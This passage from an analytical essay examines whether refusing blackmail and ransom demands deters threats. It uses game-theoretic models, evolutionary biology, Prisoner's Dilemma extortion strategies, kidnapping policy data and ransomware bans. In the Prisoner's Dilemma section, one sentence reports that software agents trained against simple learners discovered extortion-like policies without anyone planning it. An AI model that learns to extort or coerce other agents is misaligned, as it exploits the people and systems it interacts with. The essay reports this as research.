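This fits the distinction drawn by McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, between leaders who seem to have extreme preferences about one issue and leaders who seem mad about everything. McManus argues that only the narrow obsession is likely to help much in bargaining. Hitler is the main example, because during the Sudetenland crisis other governments at first believed that his extreme demands were limited to uniting Germans. By contrast, the United States regarded Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi as extreme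 or irrational in general, and used force against both of them. (It was also far stronger than either, which makes it hard to say how much their reputations mattered.)

The statistical evidence mostly suggests that a reputation for madness is a disadvantage in military disputes. In the corrected results of *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2021), leaders with such a reputation were more likely to be the target of these disputes. When they started disputes themselves, a strong reputation made the other side more likely to respond with force. A slight reputation made a forceful response less likely, but only when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

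Survey experiments give somewhat more support to the idea that seeming mad helps a leader against foreign adversaries. Schwartz (2023) ran five for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that the advantages were limited and that seeming mad significantly hurt the leader politically at home.

These studies suggest that *m* is low for the leader of a large country, whose rivals have watched him for years and use intelligence services to study him. They are weaker evidence about an anonymous blackmailer, whose story can't be checked against a public record. The historical cases may also understate how often pretence works, because historians might count a leader who pretended perfectly as a real madman.

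### When a target can pay only the blind

A rule of paying only adversaries whose commitment demonstrably did not depend on a prediction is stable if responsive adversaries who know the rule still have no reason to send threats. The target therefore has to estimate *m* as it will be after responsive adversaries have learned the rule and adapted to it. A form letter may be good evidence of an unresponsive sender today and useless a month after the first payment. Keeping the test secret helps for a while, but each payment shows onlookers a threat that passed.

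The best evidence comes from sources the adversary doesn't control, such as records held by other people or demands that known refusers received before anyone adopted the rule. A malfunctioning program usually won't come with proof that it is malfunctioning, so the target has to look for it, often before a deadline. If the adversary supplies the proof, the target should ask why he wants people to believe that his commitment didn't depend on a prediction.

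Even a perfect test of blindness will pass adversaries who blinded themselves in order to be paid, because they really are blind. The target therefore also needs evidence of how an adversary became blind, or some reason to think that few adversaries will blind themselves for this purpose.

A target that has been refusing everyone is well placed to notice if a rule of paying those who seem blind is failing, because the demands it already receives give it a rough count of the committers. Suppose it received 69 demands a year while it refused everyone. If the number rises to 150 after it adopts the rule, the rule probably attracted most of the additional demands. The target should worry most about an increase in demands that fail the test, because each of those can result in the full harm.

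The test has to be stricter when the adversary loses less by carrying out the threat. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail would have to pass more than 99.9% of the time for blackmail to be worthwhile, so almost any test would deter her. Someone who loses nothing by ruining a company will try if he has any chance of passing. The target would then need evidence that he couldn't fake, such as another company's log showing that the program started by itself while he was in custody.

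## How widespread refusal changes who makes threats

The blackmailer who writes to every dentist cares only about *x*, the share of targets who refuse. A small extension of the earlier model shows how large *x* must be before he stops. Neither the model nor the extension is a published result.

### The tipping point

Making a threat costs the adversary *t*. With probability 1 − *x* the target pays and he gains the price *c*. Otherwise he carries out the threat, which costs him *k*. Threatening is profitable as long as

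(1 − *x*)*c* > *t* + *xk*,

so he stops once the refusing share exceeds

(*c* − *t*)/(*c* + *k*).

If the price is 100, making a threat costs 10 and carrying it out costs nothing, 90% of targets have to refuse. If carrying it out costs 50, 60% is enough. (To this adversary, a population in which 40% of targets always pay is the same as a single target that pays 40% of the time, which is why Samin's rule gives the same limit.)

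The next table uses the 60% case. The harm from a refusal is 500, a tenth of adversaries are unconditional committers, and each target would receive one threat a year if every adversary were active.

| Share refusing | Who makes threats | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Everyone | – | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | Everyone | 500 | 100 | 220 |
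| 59% | Everyone | 500 | 100 | 336 |
| 61% | Committers only | 50 | 10 | 34 |
| 100% | Committers only | 50 | – | 50 |

Below the tipping point, refusers suffer the harm and deter nobody. A campaign that persuaded 59% of targets to refuse would more than triple the average loss, and persuading another 2% would cut it by nine-tenths. The drop is this sudden only because all the responsive adversaries spend the same amount on each threat. Any who spent 40 would stop making threats when 40% of targets refused.

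The average loss is higher at 100% refusal than at 61% because the extra refusers suffer more from committers and have nobody left to deter. A group that could stop just past the tipping point could therefore tolerate a larger share of committers than a lone target can, breaking even at about 29% rather than 20%.

In every row with both payers and refusers, the payers lose less. Refusal is therefore a public good, since every target would like the others to refuse and can benefit from the deterrence without refusing. A refuser does better to keep refusing only if her switch to paying would bring the responsive adversaries back, because she loses 50 by refusing and would lose 100 if they returned. Among thousands of targets, hardly anyone is in that position, and nobody could be sure of being in it.

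Burglary raises a similar problem. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compared precautions that thieves can see, such as iron bars, with ones they can't, such as a safe inside the house. If every household bought a safe, burglary would be less profitable and less common. But one household's safe has almost no effect on the number of burglaries, so people acting alone buy less hidden protection than they would agree to buy together.

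A safe protects its owner's valuables from a thief who gets into the house, but once a threat letter has arrived, refusing costs the target 400 more than paying. A target acting alone therefore has a reason not to contribute to widespread refusal.

A precaution can benefit other people far more than its owner, even when it does help the owner. Lojack is a hidden transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so installing it doesn't make a car less likely to be stolen. Any general fall in theft is therefore a benefit to other people, as *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* points out. Car theft did fall sharply where Lojack was available. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an additional unit was about fifteen times its cost, but the people who installed Lojack got less than a tenth of the total benefit,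 and demand was low.

### When adversaries can tell who refuses

Iron bars on one house also send the thief to another, which Shavell calls the diversion effect. Visible refusal can do the same if adversaries can make only a limited number of threats. A gang that can manage one kidnapping a year will take somebody other than a known refuser. A program that already sends threats to everyone has no new targets to switch to, so each known refuser reduces its income.

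Suppose there are 1,000 targets, 900 responsive adversaries and 100 committers, and each adversary makes one threat a year. If half the targets become known refusers, the responsive adversaries concentrate on the other half. A payer's average loss rises from 100 to 190, while a refuser's average loss is 50. Since no target then gains by free-riding on others' refusal, refusal should spread without a campaign.

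Refusal can also spread too far. With 300 committers and 700 responsive adversaries, a refuser loses 150. If everyone pays, each target loses only 100, so nobody has a reason to start refusing. But once about 42% refuse, adversaries redirect so many threats to the remaining payers that each payer loses more than 150. The payers then have reason to refuse too, until everyone does and each target loses 150 instead of the original 100. A law that binds only some targets, like the partial ban on ransomware payments that the British government proposed, could in principle start this process. Shavell likewise found that when precautions are visible, people may take more of them than they would choose as a group.

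This requires refusers to prove that they refuse. Anyone can announce that they refuse, so those who would give in will announce it too, and an adversary who has only the announcements to go on must again guess from the average rate of refusal.

### Who is left after the others leave

Once responsive adversaries have left, refusing looks worse in each individual case, especially if many of those who left were bluffing.

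Suppose that of every 100 adversaries, 10 are committers, 45 are responsive and carry out their threats if the target refuses, and 45 are responsive but bluffing, so they drop the threat if the target refuses. Bluffers lose only the 10 they spent on the threat when a target refuses, so they keep making threats until 90% of targets refuse. The responsive adversaries who carry out their threats stop when 60% refuse.

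| Share refusing | Active adversaries per hundred | Refusals that end in harm | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 100 | 55% | 275 | 100 |
| 60–90% | 55 | 18% | 50 | 55 |
| Above 90% | 10 | 100% | 50 | 10 |

When more than 90% of targets refuse, an official who reviewed the past year's cases would find none in which refusing had helped. Yet refusers lose less than a fifth of what they lost when everyone made threats.

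Deterrence scholars have had trouble with evidence like this. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises in which one state warned another not to attack a third. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases they examined as real tests and found at most two successes. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases because the threats weren't credible enough, which should lower the success rate because of the selection effect that Fearon describes.

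Targets in the bottom row have a reason to start paying, because payers lose 10 and refusers lose 50. If the share who refuse falls below 90%, the bluffers return. Most threats are then empty, so refusers lose slightly less on average than payers, and more targets refuse again. The share can settle near 90%, with about four active bluffers for each committer.

A stable mixture like this is plausible if both sides adjust promptly and in small steps. If adversaries respond to old news about payments and targets respond to last year's statistics, both will overshoot and the share of refusers will swing around 90%. If it fell below 60%, the adversaries who carry out their threats would return. Refusing would then cost 275 on average, giving the remaining refusers a strong reason to stop refusing.

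Without bluffers, this kind of cycle doesn't occur. Paying always costs less for a target that adversaries can't tell apart from the rest, so once targets start to give up refusal, more of them do so until everyone pays. Refusal would become widespread again only if three-fifths of targets switched back at about the same time. A government could bring this about by requiring refusal when payments mount, but if it relaxed the rule whenever threats became rare, the policy itself would create a cycle.

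### Cuckoos that punish refusal

Biologists have modelled cycles like these in birds. Great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and field studies suggest that some of them destroy the nest if the host removes the egg. According to the "mafia hypothesis", hosts raise the foreign chick to avoid this.

In the simpler model in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014), a host either accepts the parasite's egg at once or rejects it and gives in only after retaliation. When few parasites retaliate, hosts do better by rejecting first. That favours parasites that retaliate, and once these are common, hosts do better by accepting at once. Retaliation then becomes an unnecessary burden, so the parasites that retaliate decline and the cycle starts again. All the types do equally well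 at a certain mixture, but any small disturbance moves the population away from it.

*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) adds "farmers" to the earlier model. These parasites destroy nests before laying, to make the host start again. Accepting the egg doesn't prevent this, so farmers give hosts no reason to accept. The population keeps cycling only if rejecting an egg harms the host less than raising the chick. Otherwise every host ends up accepting permanently. This resembles the role of bluffers among human adversaries, where targets return to refusing only if refusal is worthwhile against someone who won't retaliate.

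If retaliators lay 84 eggs for every 100 that farmers lay, 60% of hosts accept immediately at the balance point. That share doesn't depend on how much retaliation harms the hosts, just as the tipping point doesn't depend on *h*.

A cuckoo in this model inherits its behaviour and can't choose another, so each retaliator is an unconditional committer. But the number of retaliators rises and falls with the hosts' behaviour. Selection can make a population of adversaries responsive even when none of its members is. (Whether real cuckoos do this is less certain. Retaliation is hard to distinguish from farming in the field, and biologists still disagree about whether host and parasite populations cycle at all.)

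### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that let one player fix a relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, describe the extortionate ones, which enforce

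own score − *P* = χ × (other's score − *P*).

*P* is what each player gets if neither ever cooperates, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than one. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Against an extortioner with χ = 2, a player who always cooperates averages 2.25 and the extortioner averages 3.5. If the player never cooperates, both get 1. The best response to a fixed extortioner is therefore to cooperate every time.

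Extortioners do badly in a large single population because they meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners get a payoff of only 1 each. In the simulations by Hilbe and his co-authors, extortion lost its advantage in populations of more than about ten. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that strategies of this kind can last if their players can recognise each other.

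The outcome changes if extortioners and victims belong to separate populations, which better describes kidnappers and families. Extortioners then never meet each other. They do well if they adapt more slowly than their victims, and in one simulation the slower population ended up with over 90% of the surplus. Adapting slowly might help targets too. If a legislature can't easily repeal a refusal policy, adversaries will have to do most of the adapting.

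Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) report in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that the successful strategies in large populations are generous ones that never score more than the other player. Players who cooperate with everybody do just as well among these strategies, so they can become common by chance until selfish players exploit them. Similarly, when no threats arrive, players who would give in to threats do as well as refusers, so giving in can become common without anyone noticing. If there are a few unconditional committers, players who give in do better than refusers, and giving in spreads more easily.

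Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, kept the target's strategy fixed and let the extortioner adjust. Against "unbending" strategies, an extortioner earns less the more unequal a split it demands, so it scores highest by offering an equal split. One such strategy is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise switches. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds that when players interact with their neighbours, unbending players limit the number of extortioners, however unequal a split the extortioners demand. Chen and Fu's adjusting extortioner corresponds to a responsive adversary, while Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner corresponds to an unconditional committer.

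When targets merely adapt to the behavior they encounter, other agents can learn to extort them without anyone planning it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes software agents that took account of their opponents' learning. When these agents trained against simple learners, they found policies that resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

Experiments have produced different results on how long people resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski found that people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though refusing reduced their own earnings, and that extortion earned less than generosity. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), most people gradually gave in to computer players, perhaps because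 they learned that the computer would never change its strategy, and extortion earned more than generosity.

Unlike someone carrying out a threat, an extortioner in these games who meets resistance only withholds cooperation, which leaves both players where they would be without a deal. Under Armstrong's definition, that is closer to hard bargaining than to extortion. The victim also loses only 1.25 points a round by resisting, whereas a blackmail victim may lose many times the amount demanded in a single encounter. The models are therefore more useful for showing which strategies spread than for estimating how many targets will resist.

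### Whether unconditional committers die out

A committer's income depends on the share of targets who refuse, even if he never considers it. He earns the same average amount per threat as a responsive adversary who can't identify refusers. Above the tipping point, where threats lose money on average, the responsive adversary stops but the committer continues.

If 70% of targets refuse and the tipping point is 60%, a committer loses an average of 15 per threat. With savings of 300, he can make 20 threats, of which 14 end in harm and six in payment. If everyone refuses, he loses 60 each time and runs out of money after five threats. Refusals beyond the tipping point can therefore still be useful, because they bankrupt committers sooner.

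Widespread refusal deters only committers who depend on the proceeds for their income. A group with a state sponsor or a man with a grudge and a salary can keep making threats at a loss. Someone who enjoys the harm enough to make threats without being paid has a tipping point above 100%, meaning that even universal refusal would not deter him. The rate of accidents depends on how often machines fail. Accidents should become rarer as people stop building machines for extortion, but old machines may keep running for years.

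Where most targets pay, blind committers may even do better than adversaries who make predictions. Suppose an adversary can find out for a fee *r* whether a target refuses, and then threatens only payers. Checking saves him *t* + *k* on each refuser, so it is worth the fee only if

*x* > *r*/(*t* + *k*).

With a fee of 3 and the costs used above, checking is worthwhile for adversaries only if at least 5% of targets refuse. Below 5%, adversaries who don't check earn more than those who do, and will tend to replace them.

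Unresponsive players can also survive in models of bargaining. *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* assumes a small payoff penalty for being rational instead of following a fixed rule. However small that penalty is, an evolutionarily stable population must include some players who are not fully rational.

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares "obstinate" players, whose demands ignore the opponent, with "sophisticated" players, who adapt to the opponent. If the amount at stake is certain, evolution favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and everyone ends up with an equal split. If the amount is uncertain enough, sophisticated players survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some encounters end in conflict.

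If nearly everyone gives in to threats, adversaries have little reason to find out who doesn't. The first few targets to refuse will therefore mostly be threatened by people who never checked whether they would give in. Refusing doesn't deter people who don't check, so targets can have little reason to stop giving in.

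## Kidnapping and the record of no-concessions policies

Governments have argued for half a century about whether refusing kidnappers' demands discourages kidnapping. Some kidnappers want ransom, some want their comrades released from prison, and some want publicity or to kill their hostages. The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists, while several other Western governments reportedly pay, so researchers can at least compare what happened to citizens of the two groups of countries.

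### Selten's angry kidnapper

The best-known model comes from the economist Reinhard Selten's *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1976), which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate in *Kidnapping model*. A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands *D*. The family offers *C*, which can be anything from nothing to the full demand. The kidnapper may then kill the hostage in anger, with probability

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

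where *a* is between 0 and 1. Full payment removes this risk, and an offer of nothing raises it to *a*. If he stays calm, he chooses whichever of release and killing is better for him. The police catch him with probability *q*, and if he released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

In Selten's version, a calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing earns nothing and makes capture no less likely. His bargaining power therefore comes entirely from the chance that he will lose his temper. If the hostage's death would cost the family *W*, it will pay in full any demand up to

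[*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [*W*/(1 − *q*)],

and that is what he demands. Suppose *W* is $5 million, *a* is 50% and *q* is 20%. He demands about $2.08 million and the family pays, losing $1.67 million on average because it sometimes recovers the ransom. Offering nothing would lose it $2.5 million on average.

The family is a causal agent that decides what to offer only after the kidnapper has taken the hostage. If he knew the family would offer nothing, this kidnapper would not take a hostage, since he would expect no money and some chance of prison. His temper may lead him to kill without calculating, but it doesn't make him an unconditional committer, because he kidnaps for the ransom.

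Selten's game has no committers, but one can add a share *s* of kidnappers who act whatever the family's policy is, and who have the same temper and make the same demand as the others. The family then loses less by refusing when *s* is below 1/(1 + *a*), which is two-thirds in the example and never less than half. Refusal does well partly because the kidnapper already demands as much as the family will pay, and partly because he often calms down when he gets nothing. Both may be false of a group that kills hostages deliberately.

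Better policing raises the ransom demand, because a family that expects to recover the ransom will pay more. But it also makes kidnapping less attractive. Kidnapping is worthwhile only if *aW*/(1 + *a*) exceeds *qX*, where *X* is the kidnapper's loss if he is caught after releasing his hostage. In the example, a 20% chance of capture deters him only if *X* is above $8.3 million, while an 80% chance deters him if *X* is above $2.1 million.

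In Iqbal and colleagues' model, the chance of capture depends on what happens to the hostage. If releasing the hostage makes capture more likely, perhaps because the hostage is the only witness, even a calm kidnapper may prefer to kill. If the police instead try harder to catch kidnappers who kill, they discourage kidnapping without making families more willing to pay.

### From a press conference to a policy

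The U.S. no-concessions policy grew out of a hostage crisis, not a study of deterrence. As Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Washington at first expected the country where a kidnapping took place to do whatever would free the hostage. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian, and Nixon's answer became general policy.

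Jenkins was then studying hostage-taking for RAND, an American research organisation that compared how several countries had responded. Brazil gave in, releasing 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. Uruguay refused, and guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without making demands. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas there turned to companies, whose ransom payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

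By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mostly to the destruction of the groups that carried them out. The governments used mass arrests and torture, which he doesn't endorse. Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of refusal, though Brazil's experience suggests that concessions invite larger demands.

The history of ordinary kidnapping in the United States supports Selten's emphasis on capture. Families routinely paid, and the FBI used the negotiations to trace the kidnappers. In time it was catching nearly all of them, and the crime became rare. A high probability of capture, Selten's *q*, deterred kidnappers even though families were willing to pay.

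Jenkins also asks why terrorists might disregard the American policy, using a database of 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Some kidnappers may never have heard of the policy. Remote tribal groups, or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the kidnappings.

Other kidnappers may know of the policy but not believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and the kidnappers took new hostages as they released old ones. In 2014, a Syrian jihadist group freed the journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid, but outsiders suspected a deal. Kidnappers who suspect the same count towards the error rate *e*.

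Jenkins thinks kidnappers' indifference to the policy matters most. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and most were apparently criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from a government or a family. The US government discouraged private ransoms but didn't prevent them. These kidnappers may still respond to the policies of families and employers, so indifference to a government's policy doesn't make someone an unconditional committer.

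### Three sets of numbers

Brandt and colleagues modeled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift at dates estimated from the data. They applied the model to three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay kidnappers, including France, Germany, Italy and Canada. The 64% to 87% increase in kidnappings mentioned earlier is the range across these groups for 2001–2013. From 1978 to 2013 as a whole, terrorists' success in winning concessions led to 26% to 57% more kidnappings.

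The groups differed less in practice than their reputations suggest. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession from somebody.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These figures resemble the concession probabilities of targets that sometimes give in. A kidnapper who relied on them alone would take a German and spare an American only if the concession rate needed to make kidnapping worthwhile were between about 11% and 24%. The table can't show what would happen if kidnappers never got anything, because it includes no government for which that was true.

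In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Todd Sandler, one of the study's authors, says that giving in to free one hostage leads to roughly one more kidnapping. A government that pays can also ransom the next hostage, so it isn't trading one life for another. Sandler expects terrorists to keep kidnapping Americans for publicity whatever Washington does, but thinks they would take more if it paid.

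An earlier study, *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011), supports the same conclusion. It examined 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005. Governments negotiated in a third of cases and met at least some demands in about a sixth. A 1% increase in the negotiation rate raised an index of incidents, deaths and hostages by about 0.7%. The study used earlier values in place of the current negotiation rate because attacks might also affect a government's readiness to negotiate.

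One study concludes that failed negotiations do more damage than successful ones, because a 1% increase in successful negotiations had a smaller estimated effect, only 0.37%. But successes are about half as common as failures, so a 1% increase in them adds about half as many cases. An increase of one percentage point had nearly the same estimated effect for both. The result also varied by country, and in Colombia attacks tended to fall after governments negotiated more.

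New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The Washington policy institute studied the cases of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

No-concessions policies had a much clearer link with hostages' fates. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Captors of all kinds murdered 90 Westerners, of whom 41 were American and 14 British.

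New America also points to France, where President Sarkozy promised a tougher line after a failed rescue in 2010. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in the data came after that raid. But the tougher line meant more rescue attempts as well as fewer ransoms, and five of the twelve deaths resulted from raids or reprisals for them. France also kept paying in some cases, so the twelve deaths can't all be attributed to refusing ransoms.

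### How both findings could be right

New America compares nationalities, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how a group's kidnapping rate changes after concessions. Americans could be kidnapped more often than any other nationality and still be kidnapped less often than they would be if their government paid ransoms.

The totals are also a poor measure of risk unless we know how many people were within the kidnappers' reach. France and Britain have similar populations and had similar numbers of hostages. But if twice as many Britons as French citizens had been working in dangerous places, each of them would have faced about half the risk. Jenkins notes that many of the later kidnappings took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

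A comparison of nationalities can also miss a real effect of ransoms. Kidnappers in war zones often seize whichever foreigner they can catch, and criminal gangs sell captives on to terrorist groups. Such kidnappers respond to what Westerners do on average. If French ransoms encouraged them, they would take more Americans as well as more French people, and comparing the two countries' totals would not detect the effect. Arin and colleagues found no statistically significant spillovers between countries, but they averaged over many kinds of attack.

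Secret payments make all comparisons of ransom policies less reliable. *Paying terrorist ransoms*, a review of 20 countries, found that public statements often differed from private practice. Jihadists freed four-fifths of their continental European hostages, yet the recorded concession rate for Europeans is only about a fifth. The two figures cover different groups and periods, and some hostages escape or are released without a concession, but unrecorded ransoms probably explain some of the gap.

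### The Islamic State's hostages

The Islamic State held four Americans and 16 continental Europeans in Syria. According to New America, it released 14 of the Europeans. It murdered three of the Americans, James Foley, Steven Sotloff and Peter Kassig, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity.

The American policy didn't prevent these kidnappings. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay in favour of paying, says the group made no ransom demands for 17 of its hostages until at least November 2013, many months after it seized them. It may have expected to profit from them eventually, but it doesn't seem to have needed someone ready to pay before it took a hostage. Governments' policies mattered more when it decided whom to release.

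It is much less certain that a ransom would have saved the Americans. The group reportedly asked for €100 million for Foley. In Selten's model, a family offers nothing if the demand is impossible to meet, so a kidnapper who wants money has no reason to demand that much. The figure could have been an opening bid, but the group could also have already decided to kill him. The same group may have been a "kidnapper" towards France and a "killer" towards the United States, in the terms of the hostage game described earlier.

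Refusing concessions is an especially weak deterrent against a group that gains from killing. Jenkins suggests that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government. Such a group might prefer a hostage from a country that refuses. Killing that hostage can also frighten other governments into paying for theirs. In that case the group benefits from carrying out the threat, so *k*, its cost of doing so, is negative.

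Refusal could still have denied the group money, but ransoms made up at most an estimated 4% of its income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017).

Money may matter more to other groups. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 article on West Africa by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who found that ransoms led to more terrorism in some cases. The three case studies in *Paying terrorist ransoms* show no consistent relationship between ransoms and attacks.

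Some armed groups also kidnap to govern. Wyer's *For Armed Groups, Kidnapping Is a Cruel but Effective Form of Tax Enforcement* discusses Danielle Gilbert's research on Colombia, where armed groups kidnapped nearly 40,000 people over forty years. If a group kidnaps people because they refused to pay its "taxes", it is carrying out an earlier threat. A group that needs to keep everyone else paying has a reason to keep punishing refusers even if it collects no ransom from them.

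Liu and Eisner's *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* (2024) covers 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. It links changes in a group's kidnapping to changes in activities such as raising revenue and providing public services. A count of ransoms and prisoner releases would miss much of what these groups gain from kidnapping.

### Laws against paying

A ransom ban is meant to stop each family from leaving it to other families to refuse. Italy tried one after criminal gangs carried out 487 ransom kidnappings between 1970 and 1982. The state outlawed payment, sometimes froze bank accounts and stopped insurers from selling ransom cover. In 1991, it made freezing a family's assets compulsory. Colombia also outlawed ransoms for a time. Jenkins sees little apparent effect from the bans in either country.

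The Italian measures weren't a pure test of refusal, because families that worked with the authorities could sometimes still negotiate, and others could avoid the ban by not telling the police. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) lists laws that freeze accounts or threaten families with prosecution as one reason people don't report kidnappings. If half the families stopped reporting, the official total would fall by half even if the number of kidnappings stayed the same.

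Kidnappers are also harder to catch when families keep quiet. In Selten's model, a ban on ransom payments that lowers the chance of capture could make kidnapping more attractive if families keep paying in secret. Under the FBI's approach, families could pay openly and the police learned from the negotiations.

Governments have found it just as hard to stop one another from paying ransoms. United Nations resolutions forbid ransoms to terrorists, but RUSI's *Closing the Gap* says that key signatories don't support the ban in practice. A government with a citizen in captivity faces the same temptation to pay as a family does, and can hide a payment more easily.

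### How many kidnappers respond

The estimates from Brandt and colleagues allow a rough guess at how many kidnappings depend on concessions. If concessions lead to 87% more kidnappings, then 100 of every 187, or 53%, would have happened without them, and the other 47% depend on them. With their lowest estimate, a 26% increase, the share that would have happened anyway rises to 79%.

This estimate could be too high or too low. No group of countries stopped conceding altogether, so complete refusal might deter more kidnappers than these figures suggest. But a group that would kidnap anyway can do so more often once it has ransom money, and the calculation wrongly attributes those extra kidnappings to responsive adversaries. The 53% or 79% also includes kidnappers who respond to policy but misjudge it, and those who expect someone other than the government to pay.

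Knowing exactly how much paying ransoms increases kidnapping wouldn't settle whether to pay. A 2015 West Point study that Jenkins cites found that jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Suppose that paying would reduce the American rate to 12% but lead to 87% more kidnappings. Refusing would then be better only if each ransom, together with the harm the kidnappers do with the money, outweighed 13% of the value placed on a hostage's life. If paying led to only 26% more kidnappings, the threshold would be 25%.

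If half the difference in execution rates comes from hatred of the United States, which a ransom wouldn't remove, paying would reduce the rate only to about 30%. With 87% more kidnappings, refusing would then be better however small the ransom. With 26% more, it would be better if each ransom cost more than about 8% of the value of a life. Whether refusing is better thus depends on how many of the murdered Americans a ransom would have saved, and the available data can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of hatred.

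According to the same study, jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages and other groups murdered 6%, although the British government's policy was the same towards both. Some of the hostages held by the other groups probably survived because their families or employers paid ransoms.

Databases can't record kidnappings that were deterred, so they overrepresent kidnappers whom refusal can't deter. Researchers could learn more from what kidnappers knew about the hostage's government, what they first demanded and who paid. Much of that information is in the files of private negotiators and insurers.

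## Ransomware attackers and bans on paying them

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money to restore it or keep it private. Ransomware attacks are far more common than political kidnappings. British organisations reported 1,253 ransomware incidents to the data-protection regulator in 2023, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025).

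On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Whether this protects them depends largely on whether attackers consider who will pay when choosing targets.

### What different attackers look at

Some gangs choose their victims carefully. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) models an attacker who invests in getting into a particular organisation and then bargains with it, and finds that the model matches real behaviour only if information is imperfect. An attacker may have to guess what the files are worth. The Home Office explains that criminals weigh a higher ransom against the chance of a refusal and may charge victims different amounts. Some look up the regulator's fines when they set a demand. A gang like this is a responsive adversary, because it has no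 reason to spend money attacking an organisation it expects to refuse.

Other attackers target any organisation they can get into. The cybersecurity consultant John Stark, quoted in Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022), contrasts "spear-phishing", which targets a specific organisation, with "spray and pray", in which attackers send malicious links to everyone they can. Under the most common business model, "ransomware as a service", a gang supplies software to other criminals for a cut of each ransom, so even people with little skill can attack. Like the man who writes to every dentist, an opportunistic attacker doesn't select victims by whether they would pay, so one hospital's refusal policy won't keep him out of its network.

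The two methods can overlap. An attacker who gets into a network by luck may ignore the victim's willingness to pay when he breaks in, but he can still read its financial records to judge how much it would pay before setting the ransom.

A state that wants to do damage or gather intelligence doesn't need the ransom. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no working way to recover their files. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. A month earlier, WannaCry had spread automatically between computers and disrupted the National Health Service (NHS). Both governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and victims who paid had little prospect of getting their files back.

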